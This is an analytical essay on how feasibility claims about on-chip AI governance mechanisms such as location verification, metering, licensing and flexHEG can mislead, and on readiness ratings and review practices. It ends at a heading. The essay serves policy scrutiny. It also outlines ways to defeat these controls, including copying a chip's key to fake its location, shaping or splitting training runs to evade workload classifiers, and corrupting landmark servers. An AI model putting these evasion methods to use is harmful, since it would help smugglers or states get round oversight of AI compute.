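# Review practices that keep AI governance feasibility claims honest

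## What is a feasibility claim, and how can it mislead?

Companies train the largest AI models on many thousands of specialised processors, known as AI chips. These chips are a natural place to apply rules about AI because a handful of firms design and manufacture them, and governments can restrict who buys a physical object, whereas anyone can copy data or code across the internet. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have got round the restrictions on a large scale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), Emily Tavenner's interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives one estimate that over 450,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025.

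Policy researchers have responded with proposals to build the rules into the hardware, with chips that report their location, track how much computation they do, or stop running when a licence expires. These proposals usually come with a feasibility claim, a statement that engineers can build a governance mechanism and that it will work, by some date, at some cost, against some adversary. Lawmakers rely on such statements. The Chip Security Act, a US bill of May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips. Its backers said at the time that the technology already existed, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

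A feasibility claim can mislead without being false. It may hold for one kind of chip owner but not another, or in a demonstration but not across a million chips.

### The mechanisms

A hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) is a security feature in an AI chip, or in the equipment around it, that verifies or enforces a rule about the chip's use. Some writers call it an on-chip governance mechanism. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a HEM may not need new silicon, because a software update that uses features already on the chip may be enough. Similar mechanisms are already in everyday use, such as the one that stops an iPhone from installing unauthorised apps.

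Most of the proposals depend on attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity or the software it runs. The chip keeps a private key, and its manufacturer or owner gives the matching public key to the verifier. The chip measures something, such as which firmware (low-level control software) it has loaded, and signs the result with its private key. The verifier uses the public key to confirm that the result came from that chip and that nobody altered it. Ideally, the chip takes the measurement in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor meant to keep data and code safe from the rest of the machine. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has put one in its H100.

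Metering means counting a chip's clock cycles, arithmetic operations, memory transfers or energy use. Modern AI chips already keep many of these counts. If the chip signs them, a developer could show a regulator that a training run stayed below a legal threshold.

Operating licences, also known as offline licensing, use the meter to limit how much a chip can compute. A regulator or manufacturer signs a digital permit for a fixed amount of computation. The chip checks the signature against a public key in memory that the owner cannot rewrite, then counts down as it works. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows or stops until a new licence arrives. O'Gara and colleagues describe two additions that block obvious ways to cheat. Each licence carries a serial number, and the chip rejects any number lower than the last one it used, so old licences no longer work. Each licence also names one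 device, so an owner cannot share it among many.

Location verification establishes roughly where a chip is. Satellite positioning may not work for this, because researchers have built equipment to fake GPS signals for about $200, and the signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre. The leading alternative is ping-based location verification. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge. The chip sends back a signed reply, and the server times the exchange.

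### The attacker may own the chip

A threat model describes who might try to defeat a mechanism, and with what access and resources. Much of chip security is designed to protect users from thieves and spies. But O'Gara and colleagues observe that in governance, the user, who has physical access to the chip, may want the mechanism to fail.

In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery. The usual example is a US technology company under domestic regulation. In a covertly adversarial setting, attackers will spend a good deal but still hope to avoid discovery, as a shell company might. In an openly adversarial setting, attackers spend heavily and do not care who finds out, as is true of some states.

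Existing products offer little assurance in the openly adversarial case. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) reports in an endnote that Nvidia told customers "sophisticated physical attacks" were out of scope for the security features of the H100's generation. That exclusion is reasonable, because Nvidia built the features for cloud computing, where customers share machines that someone else guards. But a policy paper that cites the same features as a foundation for export enforcement applies them to a different threat model.

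How strong the protection must be is disputed. Tamper-proof hardware is meant to prevent interference, while tamper-evident hardware shows that it has happened. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues for the tamper-evident standard, even against states. A national laboratory can open a chip and rewire its circuits with an ion beam, but doing this to thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive, and each attack would leave traces. Ansari's larger worry about states is a backdoor inserted at the factory, which would affect a whole production run. The argument for tamper-evidence works only if somebody inspects the chip afterwards, which would happen under a treaty with inspections but not if the chip were smuggled into a country that admits no inspectors.

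### The parts of a feasibility claim

Ansari complains that governance proposals invoke off-switches and metering without assessing whether anyone can build them, at what cost, on what timeline and against what threat model. Adding evidence to that list gives a complete claim five parts: what works, against whom, when, at what cost, and on what evidence. Each part can hide a lot, including in a well-known 2024 example. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Asher Brass and Onni Aarne concluded that software for ping-based verification seemed "both feasible and relatively cheap" in the near future.

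Brass and Aarne separate two tasks: finding a chip that could be anywhere, and showing that a chip is outside a forbidden country. They recommend adding the country check to chips as soon as possible, but list unresolved problems for the general search. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* says real-time tracking is "simply not feasible at scale". Both claims could be right, though they seem to conflict, because occasionally checking that a chip is outside China is a much smaller job than tracking it continuously.

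A feasibility claim can mislead if it leaves out which adversaries the system would work against. Brass and Aarne expect an imperfect system to deter owners who fear getting caught, probably including covert ones, but they grant that motivated and sophisticated adversaries could likely get around it. Their one-page executive summary gives the feasibility finding and the price, while the long discussion of attacks comes some twenty pages later.

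The timing in a feasibility claim can also be unclear. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a later IAPS report, Avellar defines "near-term" as roughly one year. Ansari uses the term to mean that a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research, which describes the remaining work but gives no date. A claim that does give a date also needs to specify what will be ready by then. Software could be ready in months while the tamper protection around it takes years (CNAS estimated 18 months to four years), and old chips would stay in service even longer.

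Brass and Aarne estimate that the whole scheme would cost under $1 million for several years, with a few dozen landmark servers at most. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. Both sums might be cheap for a government, but they differ so much that a budget officer would learn very little from the phrase "relatively cheap".

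Brass and Aarne relied on published research, public data on internet delays and a calculation. This evidence reasonably supports the claim that timing can distinguish Tokyo from Shanghai. None of it tests whether a hostile owner can fool the system, and a successful demonstration on cooperative machines would not test that either.

A feasibility claim seems to mislead most when it leaves out the adversary. One example is the claim that "existing chips could verify their location after a firmware update". AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, who doubts that the update would be much work for Nvidia. If the manufacturer and the owner both cooperate, the update may well be enough. But if the owner is a state with a hardware laboratory, its engineers could extract the chip's private key and load it onto a second machine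 in a permitted country. That machine would answer every challenge promptly and with a valid signature. The firmware would work as promised, but the verified location would be wrong and the smuggler would not be caught.

Public argument over the Chip Security Act has relied on claims like this. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's own staff had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not confirm it. Neither remark, as quoted, specifies an adversary who might try to defeat the tracking, so it is hard to tell whether the two conflict. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location verification, says that "Nvidia itself admits feasibility".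 The acknowledgement that AI Frontiers reports was narrower. Nvidia accepted that it could develop a system to transmit limited telemetry, including location, which is much easier than proving a location to someone who suspects a lie.

### What ten milliseconds can show

The timing calculation is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose a landmark server sends a challenge and receives a valid reply 10 milliseconds later. The signal had to go out and come back, so the one-way trip took at most 5 milliseconds. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, and no signal travels faster. The chip is therefore at most 5 × 300 = 1,500 km away. In general:

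maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

This gives only an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. Winding cable routes, congestion, processing time or an owner who deliberately waits can all lengthen the delay, so the chip could be anywhere from right next to the server to 1,500 km away. If every part of China is more than 1,500 km from the server, the reply rules China out. If any part is closer, the reply can't show whether the chip is in China. More servers help, because the chip must be where all their circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses the overlap to expose false locations, because the chip cannot physically be outside it. But the overlap may still be a large region.

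The choice of signal speed in a location check is part of its threat model. IAPS's worked case uses the speed of signals in optical fibre, about 200 km per millisecond, and one-way times, so there is no halving. A signal from a chip in Tokyo reaches a server in Osaka in 4.665 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 933 km of the server and outside China. A signal from a chip in Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, which allows 4,848 km, so a regulator could not exclude China and would investigate. At the vacuum speed of light, the Tokyo chip's time allows about 1,400 km, just enough to reach Shanghai, so the check no longer rules out China. The fibre figure assumes that the owner has no faster link, such as a laser or radio connection. The vacuum figure drops that assumption, but Brass and Aarne suspect from their own trials that it would fail to clear honest chips perhaps more than half the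 time.

Location verification also assumes that the reply comes from the right chip. A cheat could get around this by copying the chip's key, though not by forwarding the challenge to a distant chip, since the extra journey adds delay. To address the risk of copied keys, Tee and Happel propose in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* to identify each chip by small physical differences in how it behaves, with no stored key. They report up to 100% accuracy in re-identifying chips in small-scale tests. The servers used as landmarks must also be honest. Brass and Aarne cite research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated position by about 700 km.

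### Five practices, and how to tell whether they matter

Researchers have several ways to put the missing parts back into a feasibility claim, or to catch a claim that has outrun its evidence.

- An explicit readiness statement sets out how far developers have taken a mechanism and what work remains, sometimes on the technology readiness level (TRL) scale, which runs from 1 for a basic idea to 9 for a technology proven in operation.
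- A published list of unsolved problems tells readers which questions researchers must still answer before the mechanism can do its job.
- Review by hardware security experts puts the proposal in front of people who know how attackers break chips.
- Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, gives people the attacker's role and asks them to defeat the mechanism or the argument for it.
- Public correction means that authors openly amend or withdraw a claim after learning that it was wrong or too strong.

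These practices all sound worthwhile, but an author can follow any of them without changing how a paper presents its claims, for example by appending twelve open questions and leaving a confident abstract as it was. The useful test is whether the practice led to a change between versions in the stated readiness, cost, timeline, adversary or prominence of limits. Prominence matters because a warning that moves from page 28 to the summary reaches many more readers, even if its wording stays the same. The versions compared must also cover the same mechanism. Ansari rates location checks in software as near-term and tamper-resistant checks in hardware as needing research and development, so an author who wrote about software one year and hardware the next would appear to have grown more cautious without having revised anything.

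Evidence that a practice caused such a change comes in four grades, from strongest to weakest:

- Stated link: the authors say that a review, test or criticism led them to make the change.
- Matching change: a later text changes in the way a reviewer asked, but the authors do not say why.
- Unlinked change: a later text changes, with no visible connection to the practice.
- No change: the claim appears as before.

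When only the dates link a change to a criticism, the criticism may not have caused the change. Suppose a think tank calls a mechanism ready in January, a security engineer criticises it in March, and the September edition says it needs three more years. The engineer may have prompted the change, but somebody may also have published a new attack on the chip in those months, the manufacturer may have delayed a feature, or the authors may have reached the same conclusion on their own and been slow to publish. A match in content is better evidence than a match in dates, especially when the request was unusual. Any careful reader might ask for "more on security", but if a reviewer asks for a particular attack by name and the next version includes it, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

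People in this field also often comment on one another's drafts. Brass and Aarne thank Tim Fist, Erich Grunewald, Lennart Heim and Gabriel Kulp for discussion and input. Fist is an author of the CNAS working paper of December 2024, which acknowledges feedback from Aarne, Grunewald, Heim and Kulp. An idea can therefore reach an author long before any public criticism does, and a published review may repeat points that have already influenced the paper. Acknowledgements alone don't establish that influence, since they rarely specify what the feedback changed. A finding that a review changed nothing also deserves some caution. If an expert talked the authors out of a bad claim before publication, there is no earlier version to compare, so the most effective review practice may go unrecorded.

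## What does an honest readiness statement contain?

Technology readiness levels (TRLs), the usual way of stating how finished a technology is, come from spaceflight. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, NASA researcher Stan Sadin conceived a seven-level scale in 1974. NASA formally defined the levels in 1989 and moved to nine in the 1990s. Industry and other government bodies then took up the scale, some adjusting the definitions to their own needs. Heder (2017) describes how the practice changed again when the European Union adopted it. Most people who had to use the scale to join EU programmes had only public documents to learn its meaning from.

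The table paraphrases the nine levels listed in *Technical Readiness Levels* by DiSSCo, a European scientific-collections project. It also shows, beside the levels, the four tiers Ansari grouped them into in April 2026 to rate AI governance mechanisms.

| TRL | What engineers have done | Ansari's tier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reported the basic principles | Speculative: no clear route to building it |
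| 2 | Formulated the concept | Requires R&D: plausible, but no working prototype |
| 3 | Shown by experiment that the concept can work | Requires R&D |
| 4 | Made it work in a laboratory | Near-term: needs engineering, but no fundamental research |
| 5 | Made it work in a relevant environment | Near-term |
| 6 | Demonstrated the technology in a relevant environment | Near-term |
| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype in the operational environment | Currently deployable: a working prototype or product exists |
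| 8 | Completed and qualified the system | Currently deployable |
| 9 | Proved the system in operation | Currently deployable |

A readiness level describes what somebody has already demonstrated, so each one should come with evidence. For example, researchers need a peer-reviewed publication to leave TRL 1, according to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*. MITRE, a US non-profit that advises government, includes a column for supporting information in its own *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* and warns that users must add expert judgement to the numbers.

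Under the *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, assessors plan the work, choose a team and identify the critical technologies before they rate anything. FedTech's *What Is Technology Readiness?* (2020) quotes the guide's four marks of a good assessment: credibility, objectivity, reliability and usefulness. Brian Bothwell of GAO told the magazine that an assessment has to meet a certain standard on all four.

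The readiness scale doesn't indicate when a technology will be ready. Chevrons, the saw-toothed edges that make some jet engines quieter, went from basic concept to commercial aircraft in about seven years, a pace that a NASA manager called "almost meteoric".

### Attackers and the "relevant environment"

TRLs grade whether a technology works, but not whether it keeps working while its owner tries to break it, as a governance mechanism must. At level 9, GAO's *Technology Readiness Levels* requires successful operation in the "intended environment". A spacecraft's fuel cell has to survive a harsh environment, but not attackers looking for its weak points. A governance mechanism does face such attackers, and once one of them finds a method that works, others can use it on every chip of the same design.

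It seems right to count the attacker as part of the environment in which a technology is rated. The National Academies' *Criteria for Technology Readiness Levels* defines level 6 as testing a representative prototype in a relevant environment. For a location check on smuggled chips, that environment surely includes a smuggler. Counting attackers this way would lower many ratings. The trusted execution environment (TEE) in Nvidia's H100 would stay at level 9 for cloud customers but rank far lower against the sophisticated physical attacks that Nvidia put out of scope.

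Under a NASA rule, a proposed major improvement to a level 9 technology starts again at level 1, while the original stays at 9. That may be too strict for a hardened TEE, which would reuse much of the existing design. Still, the rule prevents the common shortcut of citing the maturity of a feature already on sale as if it applied to the tougher version that governance needs.

Passing an attack test is also weaker evidence than passing a vacuum test, because it shows only that particular people, with a particular budget and amount of time, failed to break the device. Anyone claiming a readiness level that covers attackers therefore has to report who the testers were and what resources they had.

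### Twenty mechanisms in four tiers

Ansari surveyed engineering research on chip security and proposals for governing AI through hardware, then merged overlapping ideas into 20 mechanisms. Seven monitor what chips do, six verify claims about them and seven enforce rules. Ansari rated each mechanism by its most advanced publicly documented state, with a stated rule of taking the more conservative view where sources disagreed. Finally, Ansari matched the mechanisms to four settings: domestic regulation, agreements between two states, a treaty with an inspection body, and industry self-regulation.

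Ansari's tiers are looser than the technology readiness levels (TRLs) behind them. NASA calls an application at TRL 2 speculative, with no experimental proof, but Ansari uses "speculative" only for TRL 1, so an untested idea can be classified as "requires R&D". The looseness matters more at the top tier, "currently deployable", which requires only a functional prototype or production system. TRL 7 requires a demonstration in the operational environment. Without that requirement, a system can qualify as deployable without being tested against an attacker.

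Most top-tier mechanisms are administrative. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show who used how many chips, and they can suspend accounts. Governments already control exports. The "requires R&D" tier includes most of the new hardware, such as on-chip metering, hardware off-switches and the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), a proposed design that puts a rule-checking processor and an AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. It also includes proof-of-training, in which a developer logs snapshots of a model so that an inspector can replay parts of the training to check the developer's account. One speculative scheme would allow a large training run to start only after several governments have signed for it.

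Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms treaties need most are also the least mature. A domestic regulator can order a cloud company to hand over its records, but rival states need evidence that doesn't depend on trusting each other, and most of the hardware to supply it hasn't been built yet.

The finding is a little too broad, though. Of the six mechanisms Ansari names as the core of treaty verification, four (metering, proof-of-training, flexHEG and off-switches) require R&D. Ansari rates physical inspection as currently deployable and controls on the chip supply chain as partly deployable. A treaty that relied more on inspectors would face a smaller gap. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many ideal technical solutions aren't ready, but physical access to data centres can often substitute for them. Readiness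 levels don't cover the political question of whether rival states would admit the inspectors.

### Ratings inherit their sources' claims

Ansari, the sole author, acknowledges in the limitations section that the ratings are a personal assessment of the literature, with no formal survey of experts and no independent readiness review. Ansari adds that readers should treat the engineering figures as estimates reported by others. Having one rater probably makes the 20 ratings more consistent with each other, but GAO has good reason to start its procedure with a team.

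A rating drawn from published papers can't be much more reliable than the papers. Ansari's near-term rating for location checks in software relies on the conclusion in Brass and Aarne's IAPS paper that such checks are feasible and relatively cheap, and Ansari repeats their cost estimate. A reader of both works might think the idea had been assessed twice independently, when the later rating mostly restates the earlier conclusion.

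On-chip metering has a similar problem. Ansari supports its "requires R&D" rating partly by citing *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), which rates hardware-enabled monitoring as low readiness. But that paper cites several of the same hardware proposals that Ansari reviewed. Onni Aarne also co-wrote the CNAS report on on-chip governance, the IAPS paper on location and the flexHEG reports, all of which Ansari uses. This isn't improper, but in such a small literature, several papers can agree because they share a source.

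Ansari sometimes tests what the sources say. One design for an off-switch scatters 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. Together they would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari doubts that such a small block could also hold defences against attackers who measure its power use or disturb its voltage to make it skip a check. Even if those defences tripled the size of each block, the total would be only 1.5% of the chip, so the extra area looks acceptable. Whether the blocks would survive an attack is still an open question that can't be settled by counting transistors.

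The conservative rule seems not to have been applied to physical inspection. Of the three sources on its readiness, one reports no technological hurdles to periodic visits, and another says some further research is necessary. The third says the most demanding level of auditing, which includes short-notice inspections and destructive tests of hardware, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". The cautious choice would be near-term or lower, but Ansari chose currently deployable. Perhaps the rating was only for ordinary visits, which are much simpler than the full package, in which case the entry needed two ratings.

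Nine of the 20 mechanisms get two ratings, for a total of 29. Most of the pairs separate different versions or uses of a mechanism, such as coarse and precise power monitoring. Only the ratings for workload classification, remote attestation and, to some extent, location tracking depend on how hard somebody tries to cheat. Elsewhere in the paper, Ansari distinguishes three kinds of adversary: commercial firms, well-resourced non-state groups and states. Rating every mechanism against each of them would take 60 ratings, and would let a legislator look up, for example, whether a meter that is good enough for a cloud company is also good enough for a foreign army.

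### What 95% accuracy leaves out

Workload classification is the clearest case for giving one mechanism two ratings. A regulator may want to know whether a customer's chips are training an AI model or doing something else, such as simulating the climate. Training tends to leave a pattern in power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari reports that software that learned these patterns from past jobs identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures.

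That figure needs careful interpretation even when customers are honest. If 100 of 10,000 jobs are training runs, and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job, it finds 95 of the training runs and misses five. It also wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900 jobs, so only about one in six of the 590 flagged jobs is a training run. A regulator could accept that if flags are easy to check.

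The 95% figure is almost no evidence of how well the classifier would catch a cheat. The classifier learned from jobs whose owners had no reason to disguise them, and 95% is an average over such jobs. A company with one run to hide could build a similar classifier and adjust the run's power use and traffic until the run passes. The regulator's classifier would then miss the only run that mattered and still score 95% on everybody else's. The company could also split the work. Ansari cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, a large language model, could in theory be hidden as 58 separate jobs. The scattered machines used to train another model, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes, which leaves much less network traffic to recognise.

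Ansari therefore rates the mechanism as currently deployable in cooperative environments and a version that resists evasion as near-term. Ansari is right to rate the two separately, but the second rating looks generous. Near-term begins at TRL 4, which means something has worked in a laboratory, and Ansari says nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against deliberate evasion. A version that resists evasion therefore belongs under "requires R&D" by the paper's own definitions. Scher and Thiergart, who assume the cheater is a well-resourced state, think classifying jobs from signs like power use is likely difficult, though it might work if inspectors could temporarily see the code.

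### Estimates in years

Other authors state readiness as an amount of time. The best-known figure comes from the January 2024 CNAS report, which says that chips from leading firms already have much of the necessary functionality and that the main technical challenge is hardware security, especially making chips tamper-evident and tamper-proof. The report estimates that this work could take leading firms as little as 18 months of "involved technical effort", and up to four years.

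The estimate is conditional because it counts from when leading firms commit to the work. Had they started that January, they would have finished between July 2025 and January 2028. If no firm starts, nobody can show that the estimate was wrong. It's also unclear which level of protection the estimate covers. CNAS says that the defences a chip needs depend on whether the setting is minimally, covertly or openly adversarial. It describes tamper-evidence as a relatively feasible next step and full tamper-proofing as a goal for later generations of chips. The 18 months may be for tamper-evidence and the four years for tamper-proofing, but the summary gives one range for both.

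An honest development estimate matters because other people reuse it. Ansari takes from CNAS an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop four priority mechanisms: metering, proof-of-training, flexHEG and licensing built into hardware. Ansari then adds four years, also credited to CNAS, for the new chips to spread. The total is 5.5 to 8 years, so work starting in April 2026 would finish between late 2031 and early 2034. The whole approach depends on chip manufacturing staying concentrated, and Ansari's chart shows that concentration eroding by about 2032 in the pessimistic case and 2036 in the optimistic one. Ansari therefore concludes that there is almost no room for delay.

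But the CNAS estimate was about hardening chips. Proof-of-training mainly needs protocols that researchers have not yet shown to be secure, and tamper-proofing chips will not produce them. The date for proof-of-training is unknown, but on a chart it looks as firm as the others.

Scher and Thiergart set out their assumptions more fully. They give each mechanism a feasibility rating and a range of years for designing and implementing it. High feasibility means they know of no major technological hurdles. Medium means some innovation is necessary, but fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year. All the estimates assume political will on the scale of the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call this assumption very optimistic, and they have low confidence in most of the ratings.

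Barnett and colleagues use similar words for a different scale, which rates how much of a mechanism exists today. High readiness means there are no technological hurdles, medium means significant effort remains, and low means the mechanism has no functional prototype and nobody has yet defined important parts of it. They call the ratings preliminary best estimates.

Avellar's one-year "near-term" covers several modest ways of checking on exported chips, each with a weakness. On-site inspections are effective but costly. A video walkthrough is cheaper, but the owner could stage it or fake the footage with AI. Timing checks provide little information while a chip is in transit or in a warehouse. Avellar requires only that a method make evasion more expensive, which is much easier than stopping a determined state. Even so, the one-year timeline depends on institutions as well as technology.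 Accredited private auditors could carry out the checks, but the US has no system for accrediting them yet.

Set side by side, the ratings for location checks look contradictory.

| Source | What the rating covers | Label | Time | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Timed signals from servers | High feasibility | 2–4 years | Well-resourced states |
| Barnett and colleagues | Tracking with secure hardware features | Low readiness | None | None stated |
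| Ansari | Timed signals, in software | Near-term | None | None stated |
| Ansari | Hardware with strong tamper resistance | Requires R&D | None | Owners who tamper |
| Avellar | Timed signals, for exported chips | Near-term | About 1 year | Evaders who respond to cost |

Aaron Scher co-wrote both the "high" feasibility rating and the "low" readiness rating, eight months apart, but that doesn't necessarily mean he changed his mind. A mechanism can have high feasibility and low readiness if it is easy to build but nobody has built it. The two works also rate different things. The "high" rating covers only the timing method. According to its notes, the chip must protect a private key, and it is unclear whether current chips could do so against a physical attack. Tamper-proof chips have a separate entry, rated medium, at one to five years.

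A system is only as ready as its least ready essential part. If the adversary is a state that will open the chip, a location check needs both the timing method and tamper-proofing, and the pair should be rated medium. GAO's assessors identify the critical technologies before they rate anything, which should keep them from overlooking an essential part.

### A deadline is not a forecast

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists "deployable by 2027" among the design goals for flexHEG, alongside low power consumption and compatibility with cooling systems. Companies planned to build enormous data centres between 2025 and 2030, and AI developers may keep using them long afterwards, so a mechanism that arrives late will miss those chips. This explains why deployment by 2027 would be useful, but readers could easily misread the date as evidence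 that it is feasible.

The same report contains other forecasts. The last column of the table counts each one from April 2025, when the report was published, as if work had begun immediately.

| Task | Estimate | Finish |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy a tamper-evident enclosure | 1–3 years | April 2026 to April 2028 |
| Deploy flexHEG by firmware update or retrofit, if integration is easy | 2–4 years | April 2027 to April 2029 |
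| Build flexHEG into new chips and wait for them to displace older ones | 3.7–7.9 years | About the start of 2029 to early 2033 |

The last estimate is the sum of two others. Petrie and Aarne guess that manufacturers would need one to four years to change all the leading chip designs. They estimate from an analysis of Nvidia's sales that the new chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI development. They explain that the first estimate is rough because Nvidia doesn't publish its design timelines.

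By these figures, a complete flexHEG in 2027 would have required an immediate start, easy integration and development at nearly the fastest pace estimated. Security would probably have suffered as well. The enclosure in the table is a "best-effort" design with minimal tamper evidence. The report suggests that an enclosure able to resist an openly hostile state could be a separate project, and gives no date for it. The design goals ask for a system that is both highly secure and ready by 2027, but the estimates don't show that one system could be both.

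"Should be deployable by 2027" is a requirement, so "flexHEG is deployable by 2027" would be a false summary of a report that contains that phrase. "Could be deployed within two to four years if integration is straightforward" is a conditional forecast. A simple precaution is to keep the source's original verb when summarizing such statements.

### Making a statement checkable

A readiness statement is checkable if some event could show that it was wrong. "Near-term" in Ansari's sense fails if fundamental research turns out to be necessary, but no date can refute it. Avellar's version can fail on time, provided everyone agrees when the year began. The cases above suggest that a checkable statement has to name six things:

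- **The object.** A timing method and a chip that protects its key are different products, so the statement has to say which of them it covers, and include every part that the mechanism can't do without.
- **The adversary.** This means the attacker's access, skill and budget, with a separate rating for each adversary that matters.
- **The present state.** The statement should point to the most advanced demonstration so far and say where it took place.
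- **The finish line.** A tested prototype, a product on sale and a feature on most working chips can be years apart.
- **The clock.** A duration needs a starting event, somebody to do the work and the resources they will have.
- **The basis.** An estimate may come from a test, from engineers who have built something similar or from another paper. If it comes from another paper, the statement should say so.

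Applied to location checks, the result might read like this:

> If Nvidia writes the update, firmware on chips with the H100's security features could answer timed location challenges about a year after the US government requires it. This should work against owners who are unwilling to open the chip. The evidence is published research and measurements of internet delays. Stopping owners from extracting the chip's key would require better tamper protection, which CNAS estimated in 2024 would take leading firms 18 months to four years to develop.

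That statement uses four sentences to replace the word "near-term", but it would still fit in an executive summary. It also gives critics specific claims to test, since it would be wrong if the update took three years or if somebody fooled the check without opening a chip.

### Labels in summaries and recommendations

Careful ratings don't help much if they stay in the appendix. Scher and Thiergart recommend their executive summary to most readers, and its main warning, that the vast majority of the approaches need years of R&D, is prominent. But the summary and appendix give different timelines for flexHEG. According to the summary, engineers could probably finish and test one version within two years, then add it to chips already in use. The appendix gives two to five years to design and implement the main version. These estimates have different endpoints, so they may both be right, but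 somebody who reads only the summary will see only the shorter one. The comparison with 11 September and the admission of low confidence are on page 66, although Scher and Thiergart do call the estimates rough in the summary and say that they assume substantial political will.

Barnett and colleagues repeat their readiness rating in the conclusion, saying that most plans for halting dangerous AI development rely on interventions at low readiness. They then recommend developing the technology before anyone needs it, which follows from the rating. In the abstract, however, they say only that the interventions "could allow for" a halt.

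Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) do better in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* by putting their caveat where it should be, right after the claim. In the executive summary, they say they are confident that "some variant" of flexHEG is technically feasible, then warn in the next sentence that early versions may have to compromise on security. They leave the detail about unsolved problems for later. But their claim could hardly turn out to be false, since even a weak version would count as "some variant".

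Ansari's abstract states the main finding accurately, but the ratings of several mechanisms change between sections of the paper. Identity checks on cloud customers are first rated near-term, partly because a customer rejected by one provider can split the work among others, but the discussion lists them as currently deployable. The taxonomy says attestation using TEEs requires R&D, yet Ansari later includes it in a group called "either currently deployable or near-term". The discussion omits the second rating for workload classification, and the summary table omits the "requires R&D" rating for tamper-resistant location tracking. The same table also omits the better rating for supply-chain controls, so this looks more like carelessness than salesmanship. Still, most of the errors make a mechanism sound readier than it did a few pages earlier.

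The ratings shape Ansari's advice to policymakers, which is to fund research on mechanisms in the two lowest tiers and not to pass laws as if those mechanisms already existed.

The CNAS report's key findings include both an optimistic statement, that much of the functionality is "already widely deployed", and a cautious one, that existing technology needs hardening before anyone relies on it against an adversary. Quoting only the first can make on-chip governance sound nearly finished. CNAS takes both into account in its recommendations. It proposes that the Commerce Department grant export licences for different regions according to each chip's security features, and that officials rely on the mechanisms in harder settings only as testing proceeds. A company could then sell a chip that was ready for low-risk customers while still developing the protection it would need in China.

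## Do lists of unsolved problems restrain the claims made beside them?

A readiness rating reduces a mechanism to a label. Some authors also list the problems engineers must solve before the mechanism can work, and note which are still open. A legislator can ask more specific questions at a hearing after reading that nobody has worked out how to cool an AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure than after reading only that the mechanism "requires R&D".

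Authors who list what could go wrong seem to write more cautious summaries and recommendations only some of the time.

### Necessary conditions and research agendas

The phrase "open problems" can refer to two different kinds of document. A list of necessary conditions concerns a single mechanism, which won't work unless engineers solve every problem on the list. A research agenda is a collection of worthwhile projects, published to attract researchers and money, and if one project fails, the others keep their value.

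A simple way to tell which unsolved problems limit a feasibility claim is to ask what would happen if a given problem were never solved. If tamper protection never holds up against states, an off-switch that relies on it won't either. But chip governance can proceed even if nobody ever finds a fair way to share out publicly funded computing time.

Both of those items appear in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue by 33 authors. It covers topics from training data to chips to watermarks on AI-generated text, with more than 90 example research questions. It is meant for researchers and research funders, and includes a table that directs cryptographers, hardware engineers and others to the problems that suit them. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues call many of the tools "hypothetical and speculative" and make no claims about the feasibility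 of developing solutions. They don't expect one governance system to use all the solutions, and they say that solving every problem in the catalogue would not solve AI governance.

An agenda like this can still contain necessary conditions for particular mechanisms, and readers have to pick them out for themselves.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides the enforcement of an international AI agreement into three problems: preventing escape from the control regime, preventing uncontrolled acquisition of resources, and detecting hidden capacity. It then examines where enforcement becomes infeasible as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks. This is more informative than marking each problem "open" or "solved", because many are solved for large violations and open for small ones. Inspectors might reliably find a secret site with 100,000 chips but have little hope of finding one with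 500.

### The entry on trusted execution environments

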